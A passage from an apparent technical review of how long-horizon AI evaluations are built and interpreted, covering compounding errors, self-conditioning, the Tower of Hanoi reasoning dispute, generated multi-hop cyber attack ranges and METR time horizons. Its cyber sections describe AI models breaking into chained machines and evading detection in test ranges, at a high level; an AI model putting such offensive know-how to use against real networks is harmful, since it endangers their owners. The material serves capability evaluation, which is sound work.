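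*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success-by-length curve of the usual shape is consistent even with a failure rate that rises within each task. Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. In the mixed example above, two runs of the same hundred-step problem both succeed 41% of the time, compared with 21% if all the problems were equally hard.

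Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. It suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in an older data release, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires observing the same task at several lengths. This is easy to do with a task generator, for example by stopping the same plan after 10, 20 and 40 steps.

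### Long tasks with no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail on long tasks even when given the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. In one example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) bring the total to 57, and the next words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39.

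The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so the task tests only execution. Turn accuracy counts an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy requires every total so far to be right.

The main experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each completed 100 runs with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average per-step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. The first turn is easier than later ones because the total begins at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

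In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at lookups alone and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of supplied numbers, and faster when they had to combine this with lookups. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Self-conditioning and the effect of thinking

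Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy further. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that models learn to predict likely continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

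Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in their earlier answers rose, so greater size had fixed the problem with long inputs but not self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, can't explain the model's first mistake. It therefore has no effect on s as defined above, or on task accuracy when a single mistake fails the task. It does affect accuracy on tasks that allow recovery.

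Qwen3 models in thinking mode showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, and removing their earlier reasoning from the input may also have helped. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or recheck their totals did not reliably prevent self-conditioning. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only on tasks where the latest state contains everything the model needs.

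Thinking also lengthened the tasks that models could complete in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. With thinking, DeepSeek's R1 passed 100, and other models of 2025 reached these lengths:

| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
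|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the compounding formula to the 80% threshold. GPT-5's lead is large, but these models had only 20 to 50 runs each. A score of 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy from 56% to 94%, so the order of Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could be due to chance.

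Because a list of numbers can be added in parallel, the researchers also tried chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split up, and found a similar pattern. They caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks, partly because real tasks may have several correct plans. They also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

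### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for N = 3, then roughly linear growth |
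| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly linear growth |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they mostly had many tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

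In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the original test counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs as failures, although they have no solution when the boat holds three. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions can exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves as they reason, but corrected this in a revised version.

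The corrected estimate weakens the objection, because most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen argues that models cut their answers short anyway, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping to avoid a long answer. When asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models did very well. Lawsen admits that this test was small. It also shows only that the models could write a well-known algorithm, which is weak evidence that they could carry it out.

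Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the first mistake usually comes early, when the model is still far from its output limit. With ten disks, it comes around move 100 of 1,023. This is good evidence that the output limit isn't the cause, but weak evidence of a planning failure, because a constant per-move success rate of 99% would also put the first mistake at move 100 on average.

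Since each extra disk doubles the number of moves, compounding alone can look like a sudden collapse. With a per-move success rate of 99.5%, the formula gives:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Success | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine. At the same per-move success rate, its expected score with nine disks would be about 3%, and all 25 attempts would fail about 43% of the time. The collapse could therefore have happened without any change in how R1 handled each move. But a constant rate doesn't fit the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

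Another reply concerned randomness in how models choose each token. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness, and R1's accuracy still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still make errors in tracking the disks.

In the most informative test, the prompt supplied an algorithm, but accuracy did not improve. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so this result suggests that the models were failing at execution. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Hanoi failures the same way. The Checker Jumping algorithm only tries each legal move and backs up when stuck, so the models still had to search.

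In River Crossing, by contrast, small slips are unlikely to explain the failures. With three pairs, the models usually failed although the solution takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake came as early as move 4. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 moves about 90% of the time. The models probably failed to find a plan or misapplied the rule about agents.

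### A replication with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. To keep Hanoi answers short, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the latest position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so a limit on the length of one answer can't be the whole explanation. But a complete eight-disk solution takes 255 correct moves, so errors could still compound. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often repeated cycles of legal moves.

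On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. This requires very little planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two, so the earlier failures on three pairs were not common to all reasoning models of the time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

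### Checks to run after a fall in accuracy

The following order rules out faults in the test before looking for faults in the model:

1. Confirm that every instance has a solution, using a solver or a plan saved by the generator.
2. Test the scorer on correct plans, including alternative ones and answers in slightly different formats. Then read some of the model's failures. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost marks in Sinha and colleagues' test by writing its working inside the answer tags. Also check that the prompt and scorer agree. Shojaee and colleagues' Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, but the scorer accepted any valid plan.
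3. Check for token and context limits. Estimate the length of a correct answer, record why each response ended, as Rameshkumar and colleagues did on DeepRD, and look for answers that trail off. Rerun some failures with a higher limit.
4. Supply a correct plan and ask the model to carry it out, reporting the state after each step. If accuracy falls as fast as it did without the plan, execution errors are enough to explain the fall.
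5. Start the model at different points along a correct plan and ask for the next move only. Errors where it has to choose between branches suggest a planning failure. Errors where the next move is obvious suggest trouble with tracking the state or reading a long input.

Steps 1 to 3 may change the scores, so rerun the length curve before going on to step 4. Suppose the corrected results are:

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
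|---|---|---|
| Model finds and carries out the plan | 85% | 20% |
| Model carries out a supplied plan | 92% | 60% |
| Estimated success at finding the plan | 92% | 33% |

The last row divides the first row by the second, which assumes that the model carries out its own plans as reliably as supplied ones. If errors compound over the steps of a plan, execution accuracy should fall from 92% to 66%, close to the observed 60%. Most of the remaining fall in accuracy comes from the model failing to find a plan.

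### How many attempts at each length

A score of zero can be misleading when there are few attempts, as with DeepRD's ten per combination. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in m independent attempts is (1 − p)ᵐ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)
for m = 10:   1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.259
```

No successes in ten attempts therefore still allows a true success rate of up to about 26%. More attempts lower the bound:

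| Attempts, all failed | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the true rate | 26% | 11% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

A model that fails all ten attempts at an eight-disk Hanoi puzzle could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). The shortest solution takes 255 moves, so a 26% success rate corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy per move, assuming that errors are independent and any error ruins the attempt. Ten failures therefore do not show that the model is bad at individual moves.

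Showing that accuracy differs between two plan lengths takes more attempts than showing that it is low at one. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 385 attempts at each length. An evaluator with a limited budget will learn more from many attempts at a few well-separated lengths than from ten attempts at each of many lengths.

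The attempts should also use different problems. Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles have one fixed starting position at each size, so their 25 attempts measure how consistently a model solves that position. For a claim about a whole class of plans, most attempts should be on new problems, with a few repeated runs to separate differences between problems from chance errors on the same problem.

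## Generated attack chains in cyber evaluations

To steal data from a company's internal network, an intruder usually has to break into several machines in turn. Most cyber benchmarks test the necessary skills separately, and strong models now pass many of those tests. Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard single-objective challenges at least once. It also solved 7 of 11 scenarios that required a sequence of steps, but its average success rate on them was 28%.

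Evaluators want tasks with many dependent steps. Hand-built cyber ranges are few and their attack routes are fixed, so researchers have begun to generate attack chains with software. A generated chain is a plan, and it can mislead evaluators in the same ways as a generated graph.

### Hops and attack graphs

A hop is one break-in that uses the access gained so far. In the first hop, the attacker breaks into a machine that outsiders can reach. From there, the attacker can contact machines that outsiders can't reach, and breaks into one of them in the second hop.

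An attack graph shows which steps make other steps possible. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) uses these graphs to train attackers and defenders. Each node in its graphs is either an attack step or a defence step, which blocks certain attack steps. An "or" attack step becomes available after any one of the steps leading to it is completed, and an "and" step only after all of them are. An attack tree is a simpler version with a single goal and no loops.

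These are the preconditions and effects of ordinary planning. In Nyberg and colleagues' simulator, an attacker never loses a completed step, so no move can put the goal out of reach when there is no defender. Mistakes matter more in real intrusions, because one careless move can raise an alarm.

### How RangeFactory builds a range

Jiang and colleagues designed RangeFactory to join separate vulnerable programs into networks that an attacker has to cross. It works in four stages:

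1. An agent attacks each program on its own, then tests what the foothold allows, such as reading files or running commands. The result is a vulnerability unit, which records what the attack needs and what it provides. This worked for 239 of 257 programs.
2. Another agent writes network templates. The benchmark uses five, each with three tiers and one vulnerable machine per tier. Each template comes in four sizes, which makes 20 configurations.
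3. A composer fills the three positions with units that fit together. If an attack has to run commands from the previous machine, for example, a foothold that only allows reading files is not enough. The composer rejected 21,949 of 23,789 combinations, leaving 1,840 candidate ranges.
4. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attacks each candidate, with the working procedures from the first stage to help it. RangeFactory kept the 1,148 ranges that the agent completed.

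Those 1,148 ranges form the benchmark RangeBench. They contain 287 different chains, each placed in networks of four sizes.

The last stage catches faults that simpler checks miss. In a trial with 200 combinations, 190 passed every check on the machines and their connections, but the agent completed only 120. When the composer combined units at random, 88.5% passed those checks and the agent completed 4%. An evaluator who checked only that the machines were running would have kept many ranges with no known solution.

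### What RangeBench measured

Each vulnerable machine has a hidden objective, so a single run shows how many hops the model completed. Four models attempted every range once per condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main condition, the prompt gave the network map, the services to target, the known vulnerability in each and any credentials required. It did not explain how to exploit them. These are the results in per cent:

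| Model | First hop | First two hops | All three | Finished, of those past the first hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 53.0 |

(The two-hop figures for the last three models follow from their average progress along the chain, which is the mean of the three success rates.)

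Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got past the first hop failed to finish. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap" that accumulates with depth.

They also varied the size of the surrounding network while keeping the chain the same:

| Model | About 7 nodes | 12 | 31 | 50 | Median minutes, 7 nodes | Median minutes, 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 33.2 | 56.7 |
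| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 35.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 19.0 | 35.0 |

This is a good way to separate the number of objects from the length of the plan. However, in the largest networks, the median run lasted about an hour for two of the models. Runs were limited to one hour, so some of these may have failed for lack of time. The recorded times include delays that don't count towards the limit, so a median can exceed 60 minutes. The time limit can't fully explain the drop in success, because GPT-5.6-Luna usually stopped much earlier and its success rate fell by about as much.

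The information in the prompt made a much larger difference:

| Model | Entry address and goal | Network map added | Services, vulnerabilities and credentials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The last column supplies much of the plan, so the results by depth come from the condition that requires the least planning. The vulnerabilities are also public, and Jiang and colleagues note that naming them may help a model recall what it already knows.

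### Why the gap doesn't show worsening plans

A model that has passed the first hop must complete two more to finish. If both succeed at the same rate, the compounding formula makes that rate the square root of the share of runs that finish:

```
Kimi-K3:          √0.755 = 0.87
GLM-5.2:          √0.656 = 0.81
DeepSeek-V4-Pro:  √0.626 = 0.79
GPT-5.6-Luna:     √0.530 = 0.73
```

A constant success rate of 73% to 87% per hop would produce the whole gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that planning gets worse with depth, or even that later hops are harder.

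Dividing each success rate by the one before it gives a rate for each hop:

| Model | First hop | Second, after the first | Third, after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 69.8% | 76.1% |

Every model did worst on the first hop, and none did noticeably worse on the third than on the second. A model that refuses the task or can't handle the range at all usually fails at the first hop, so the runs that continue are probably the more promising ones, and better results on later hops don't mean that models improve as they go. The differences between the second and third hops are also small for a sample of 287 chains.

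Two later hops are too few to rule out a decline in the success rate per hop. Suppose one model succeeds at 87% of hops throughout, while another starts at 88.5% and loses three percentage points with each further hop. Both complete two hops about 76% of the time, but over ten hops the first succeeds 25% of the time and the second 5%.

Kimi-K3's runs with less information fit the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues collected about 1,100 runs in which the model received only the entry address and the goal. It passed the first hop in 46.3% of them and completed the chain in 15.1%, which implies a success rate of about 57% at each later hop. Success at each hop was about a third lower than in the full-information runs. These reductions compounded, so the completion rate fell from 55.7% to 15.1%.

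An evaluator would have to start some runs partway along the chain, with the earlier footholds already in place, to tell whether a model fails because the vulnerabilities are harder or because it loses track of a long attack. Jiang and colleagues say their protocol did not include such runs.

### One shape of chain

Ignoring program names, all 287 chains have the same attack graph, a line of three break-ins. The chains differ in their vulnerabilities, which come from 113 products. This variety is more useful than changing node names because each vulnerability takes different knowledge to exploit, but the chains still test only one structure.

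The extra machines in larger networks give the model more to examine but play no part in the intended attack. The generator doesn't build dead ends several hops long, routes that merge, or steps that need the results of two separate break-ins. RangeBench therefore does little to test whether a model can choose between long routes.

Its chains may also take fewer steps than the designer planned if a model finds another weakness. The validating agent showed that the intended route works, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it is the only one.

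Each hop contains many actions. Kimi-K3 made a median of 138 tool calls per run, so a three-hop attack can be a long task without requiring a deep plan. It helps to report both the number of hops and the number of tool calls.

### Selection by a validating agent

RangeFactory discarded 38% of its candidate ranges because an agent failed to complete them, though some were probably solvable. In the trial with 200 combinations, the agent failed on 70 ranges that had passed the earlier checks. The researchers traced 24 of these failures to conflicts between the parts and attributed the other 46 to the agent's attack.

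Jiang and colleagues gave 150 rejected ranges to Kimi-K3 to estimate how many solvable ones they had discarded, and it completed 12. The true share of solvable ranges may be higher, since a range that two agents fail to complete can still have a solution. The accepted set probably contains too few difficult ranges. It doesn't seem to favour DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model used to select it, because that model came third of four.

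If RangeFactory built longer chains under the same limits, selection could distort comparisons between lengths. The validating agent had 300 turns and one hour for three hops, or 100 turns and 20 minutes per hop. On a ten-hop chain, it would have 30 turns and six minutes per hop, so only chains with quick break-ins would pass validation. Models might then look better at long attacks because each step was easier, as with the warehouse tasks that had to pass a ten-second solver.

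The results by network size may have a similar problem. Every chain passed validation at all four network sizes or at none, which is surprising for an agent that failed more than half of its first attempts in the trial. If RangeFactory dropped a chain whenever it failed at one size, it removed the chains most sensitive to network size. The observed fall of about ten points would then be smaller than the true fall.

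### CyScenarioBench's three levels

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is the source of the 11 scenarios on which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28%. Its design divides cyber tasks into three levels:

| Level | What the model has to do | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use a single skill, such as writing a piece of code | Putting steps in order and adapting to results |
| Path | Complete several steps along one branch of an attack tree | The choice among complete routes |
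| Campaign | Carry out a full simulated attack with several possible routes | Some of the complexity of real organisations |

RangeBench is closest to the path level. At the campaign level, a model may have to abandon a route that leads nowhere. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled.

Irregular starts from real incidents. It works out which decisions the attackers faced, sets them out as an attack tree, and builds a new environment around the tree. It keeps the scenarios private so that they don't enter training data, but this also prevents outsiders from counting the steps or checking which structures occur.

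Newer models have improved quickly. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. (The earlier report counted 11 scenarios, which may be why Sol's average was 28% there.)

Irregular says Sol's performance degrades when a task needs "sustained logical coherence over long horizons". The published scores don't establish this, because the compounding of failures at individual steps could produce a similar result. Sol's average on single challenges was 98% for attacks on simulated networks, 91% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 56% for avoiding detection. At 91% per step, the chance of completing 13 or 14 steps is about 28%. For just two steps as hard as the detection challenges, it is 31%.

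By the same arithmetic, Astra's improvement from 27% to 59% on 14-step chains requires the per-step rate to rise from about 91% to 96%.

Irregular could use the three levels to run a better test by taking one branch of an attack tree, measuring the model's success rate on each step separately, and multiplying the rates. If the success rate on the whole branch were much lower than the product, having to combine the steps would be lowering the model's performance.

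### Families of equivalent challenges

A model may also succeed because a task looks familiar. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites the Python code of capture-the-flag challenges without changing what the programs do, so the original attack still works. The tool turns each challenge into a family of 24 versions.

The researchers made families from 16 challenges and ran 13 model configurations five times on each version. These are some of the success rates:

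| Change to the code | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals that have no effect | 95.1% |
| Added functions that have no effect | 94.3% |
| Added loops that have no effect | 88.5% |
| A mixture of all four additions, similar in total size | 64.0% |
| New names and the mixture | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

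The models relied little on meaningful names, unlike some of the planning models tested earlier. They had much more trouble with the mixture of changes, although it added about as much code as a single type of change.

The top figure of 98.0% partly reflects how the researchers chose the challenges. They used only those that 2025 models could already solve reliably, which was sensible for measuring a decline but ruled out 16 of the 18 Python challenges in Cybench, one of their two sources.

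Three of the 16 challenges can be solved by running the supplied program, perhaps with some input, without reading the code. Nearly all the models solved every version of these three. If every model did, the success rate on the other 13 challenges after encryption and compression was about 12%, compared with the reported 28.4% on all 16.

In 97.9% of failed runs, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, while only 1.1% failed because of a wrong answer. In one failed run, the model wrote a correct script for decompressing the code but had too few tokens left to finish. A larger limit would probably raise some of the scores.

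The mixture of additions nearly doubled total tool calls, from 4,440 to 8,776. Two challenges can therefore share a method of attack but require different numbers of actions. An evaluator who uses such families to vary the surface of an attack chain should check that the amount of work stays similar.

### Trained agents on new and larger networks

Simulators allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose which networks an agent trains on. Nyberg and colleagues made 30 variants of a 37-machine network, each with a different subset of the machines. They trained an attacker on 15 variants and tested it on the other 15. Its average score (higher is better) was −288 on the training variants and −301 on the new ones. Breadth-first search scored −717.

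This is good evidence of transfer to new combinations of familiar machines. It doesn't test longer attacks, since the two sets of networks were similar in size. The search methods were easy to beat because they had no way to distinguish useful steps from wasted ones.

The defenders trained on the variants and then had to protect all 37 machines in a larger network. When alerts were always correct, the trained defender scored −6,501, while a simple rule that responded wherever an attack step appeared scored −6,147. A defender could therefore do well in the larger network without planning ahead.

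*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested defenders on random networks of 10 to 100 machines. The best agent, trained on one network of 40 machines, stayed nearly perfect on networks of up to 50, but its performance declined on larger ones. A simpler version started slightly lower but declined more slowly as networks grew.

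Whether an agent transfers at all often depends on how it represents the network. In a different simulator, King and colleagues shuffled the order in which the machines were listed. Performance changed by less than 2% for agents that read the network as a graph, but dropped almost to the level of random actions for an agent that relied on fixed positions.

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained attack agents on five versions of a network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Agents that relied on particular addresses failed, while those that described machines by their role did much better. Agents based on language models had the highest success rate, although they sometimes repeated themselves or got stuck trying invalid actions.

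Attacking a larger network doesn't necessarily take a longer plan, because adding user machines gives the attacker no more tiers to cross. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), for instance, reports steady results when the number of user machines changes within a fixed set of sub-networks.

Few researchers have trained agents on small networks and tested them on larger ones. Ondřej and colleagues list 11 earlier studies, eight of which tested agents on unseen networks. Only one of them went from smaller to larger networks, and the list gives no numerical results for it.

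*NASimJax* (2026) provides a generator that draws each training network from an adjustable distribution. Researchers could use such a generator to train attackers on routes of up to three hops and test them on six-hop routes, while keeping the number of machines the same.

### What a generator would need

RangeFactory's format allows longer and branching chains, although the reported experiments use neither. To support a claim about longer chains, its generator or a similar one would need the following:

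- **Several lengths.** Chains of 3, 6 and 12 hops would show whether the rate per hop changes. Each length should have the same mix of dead ends, merging routes and steps with more than one requirement.
- **The same vulnerabilities at different depths.** If a vulnerability appears early in some chains and late in others, an evaluator can compare success on it at each position.
- **Runs that start partway.** These show how well a model handles a late hop when it hasn't had to complete the earlier ones.
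- **A check for other routes.** The designer can repair one intended vulnerability at a time and see whether an agent still reaches the goal. An attack graph can also give the shortest route, but only among the steps that it includes.
- **Validation that is equally strict at every length.** The validating agent's limits should grow with the number of hops, and the evaluator should report how many candidates it rejected at each length.
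- **Limits that grow with the task.** The tested models also need more turns and time for longer chains, and the report should say how many runs reached a limit.

The generator would also need to produce enough separate chains. Results from the same chain placed in four networks are related, so Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as their sample. Their deliberately cautious bound on a difference between two conditions is 16 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 740 chains. A less cautious method would need fewer, but adding background machines to the same chains would not be a substitute for new chains.

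## Task length in hand-built ranges and time-horizon suites

Experts who build long tasks by hand face the same problems as the designers of task generators. A short security task might ask a model to find one hidden password, and a long one might ask it to take over a company's network. The long task also needs different skills, and probably a different scorer and a bigger computing budget. If a model does worse on it, the reason could be the length or any of these other differences.

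### The AI Security Institute's two ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has two cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment.

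According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

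If two equally good models each made ten attempts, their completion counts would differ by three or more roughly a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The Cooling Tower completions are stronger evidence. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that range, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

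### Why one route can't give a length curve

In The Last Ones, step 20 is always the same job, so the range can't separate the effect of being 20 steps into an attack from the difficulty of that job. More attempts don't help, because each one repeats the same route.

The first Mythos Preview results fit two very different explanations. The three complete attempts account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps each.

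- Every step may have carried the same risk. A success rate of 97.6% per step would give an average of 22 steps and a completion rate of 46%. Three or fewer completions in ten would then happen about a quarter of the time.
- One step may have been hard. A model that always completed 18 steps, got past the next one 30% of the time and never failed after that would also average about 22.

If the risk of failure is the same at every step, doubling the length of the route would cut the completion rate from 46% to about 21%. If one step causes all the failures, adding 32 easy steps would not change the rate.

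AISI acknowledges this problem. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says the results can't show whether such a model lacks the skill for one step or can't sustain a long plan. Starting some attempts at step 12, with the earlier access already in place, would help to tell. A length curve would also need several routes at each of several lengths. (RangeBench has the opposite limitation, with hundreds of routes that all have three hops.)

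### Targets that don't fight back

Neither of AISI's ranges has active defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests on passive targets are becoming too easy. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, security challenges that people had struggled with in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot's help. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers expect undefended ranges to become too easy as well, and say that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

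Defenders matter especially for claims about long attacks, because each extra action gives them another chance to detect the intruder. If each step carries a 2% risk that a defender notices and ends the attack, the intruder survives 6 steps 89% of the time but 32 steps only 52%. In an undefended range, longer attacks don't carry this added risk. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that adding defenders run by language models significantly lowered the attackers' success rate.

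### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon uses many tasks of different lengths instead of one long route. METR calculates it in four stages:

1. Find the human time for each task. METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. If there are no usable timings, a researcher estimates the time.
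2. Run the model several times on each task and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as human time increases.
4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula for the curve. With t as the human time, h as the 50% horizon and β as the steepness, it is equivalent to:

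```
P(success)  = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)
```

If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is still two hours, but the 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. Quoting only one horizon therefore hides how reliable the model is on shorter tasks.

The suite contains groups of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a group of n a weight of 1/√n. A group of sixteen similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

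The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time must decide many of these outcomes.

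### What else changes along the time axis

METR's January 2026 suite contains 66 short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of long optimisation problems in AI research. METR says the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have "a lot of influence" on the results.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers. The model seems unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up a noticeable share of the long tasks.

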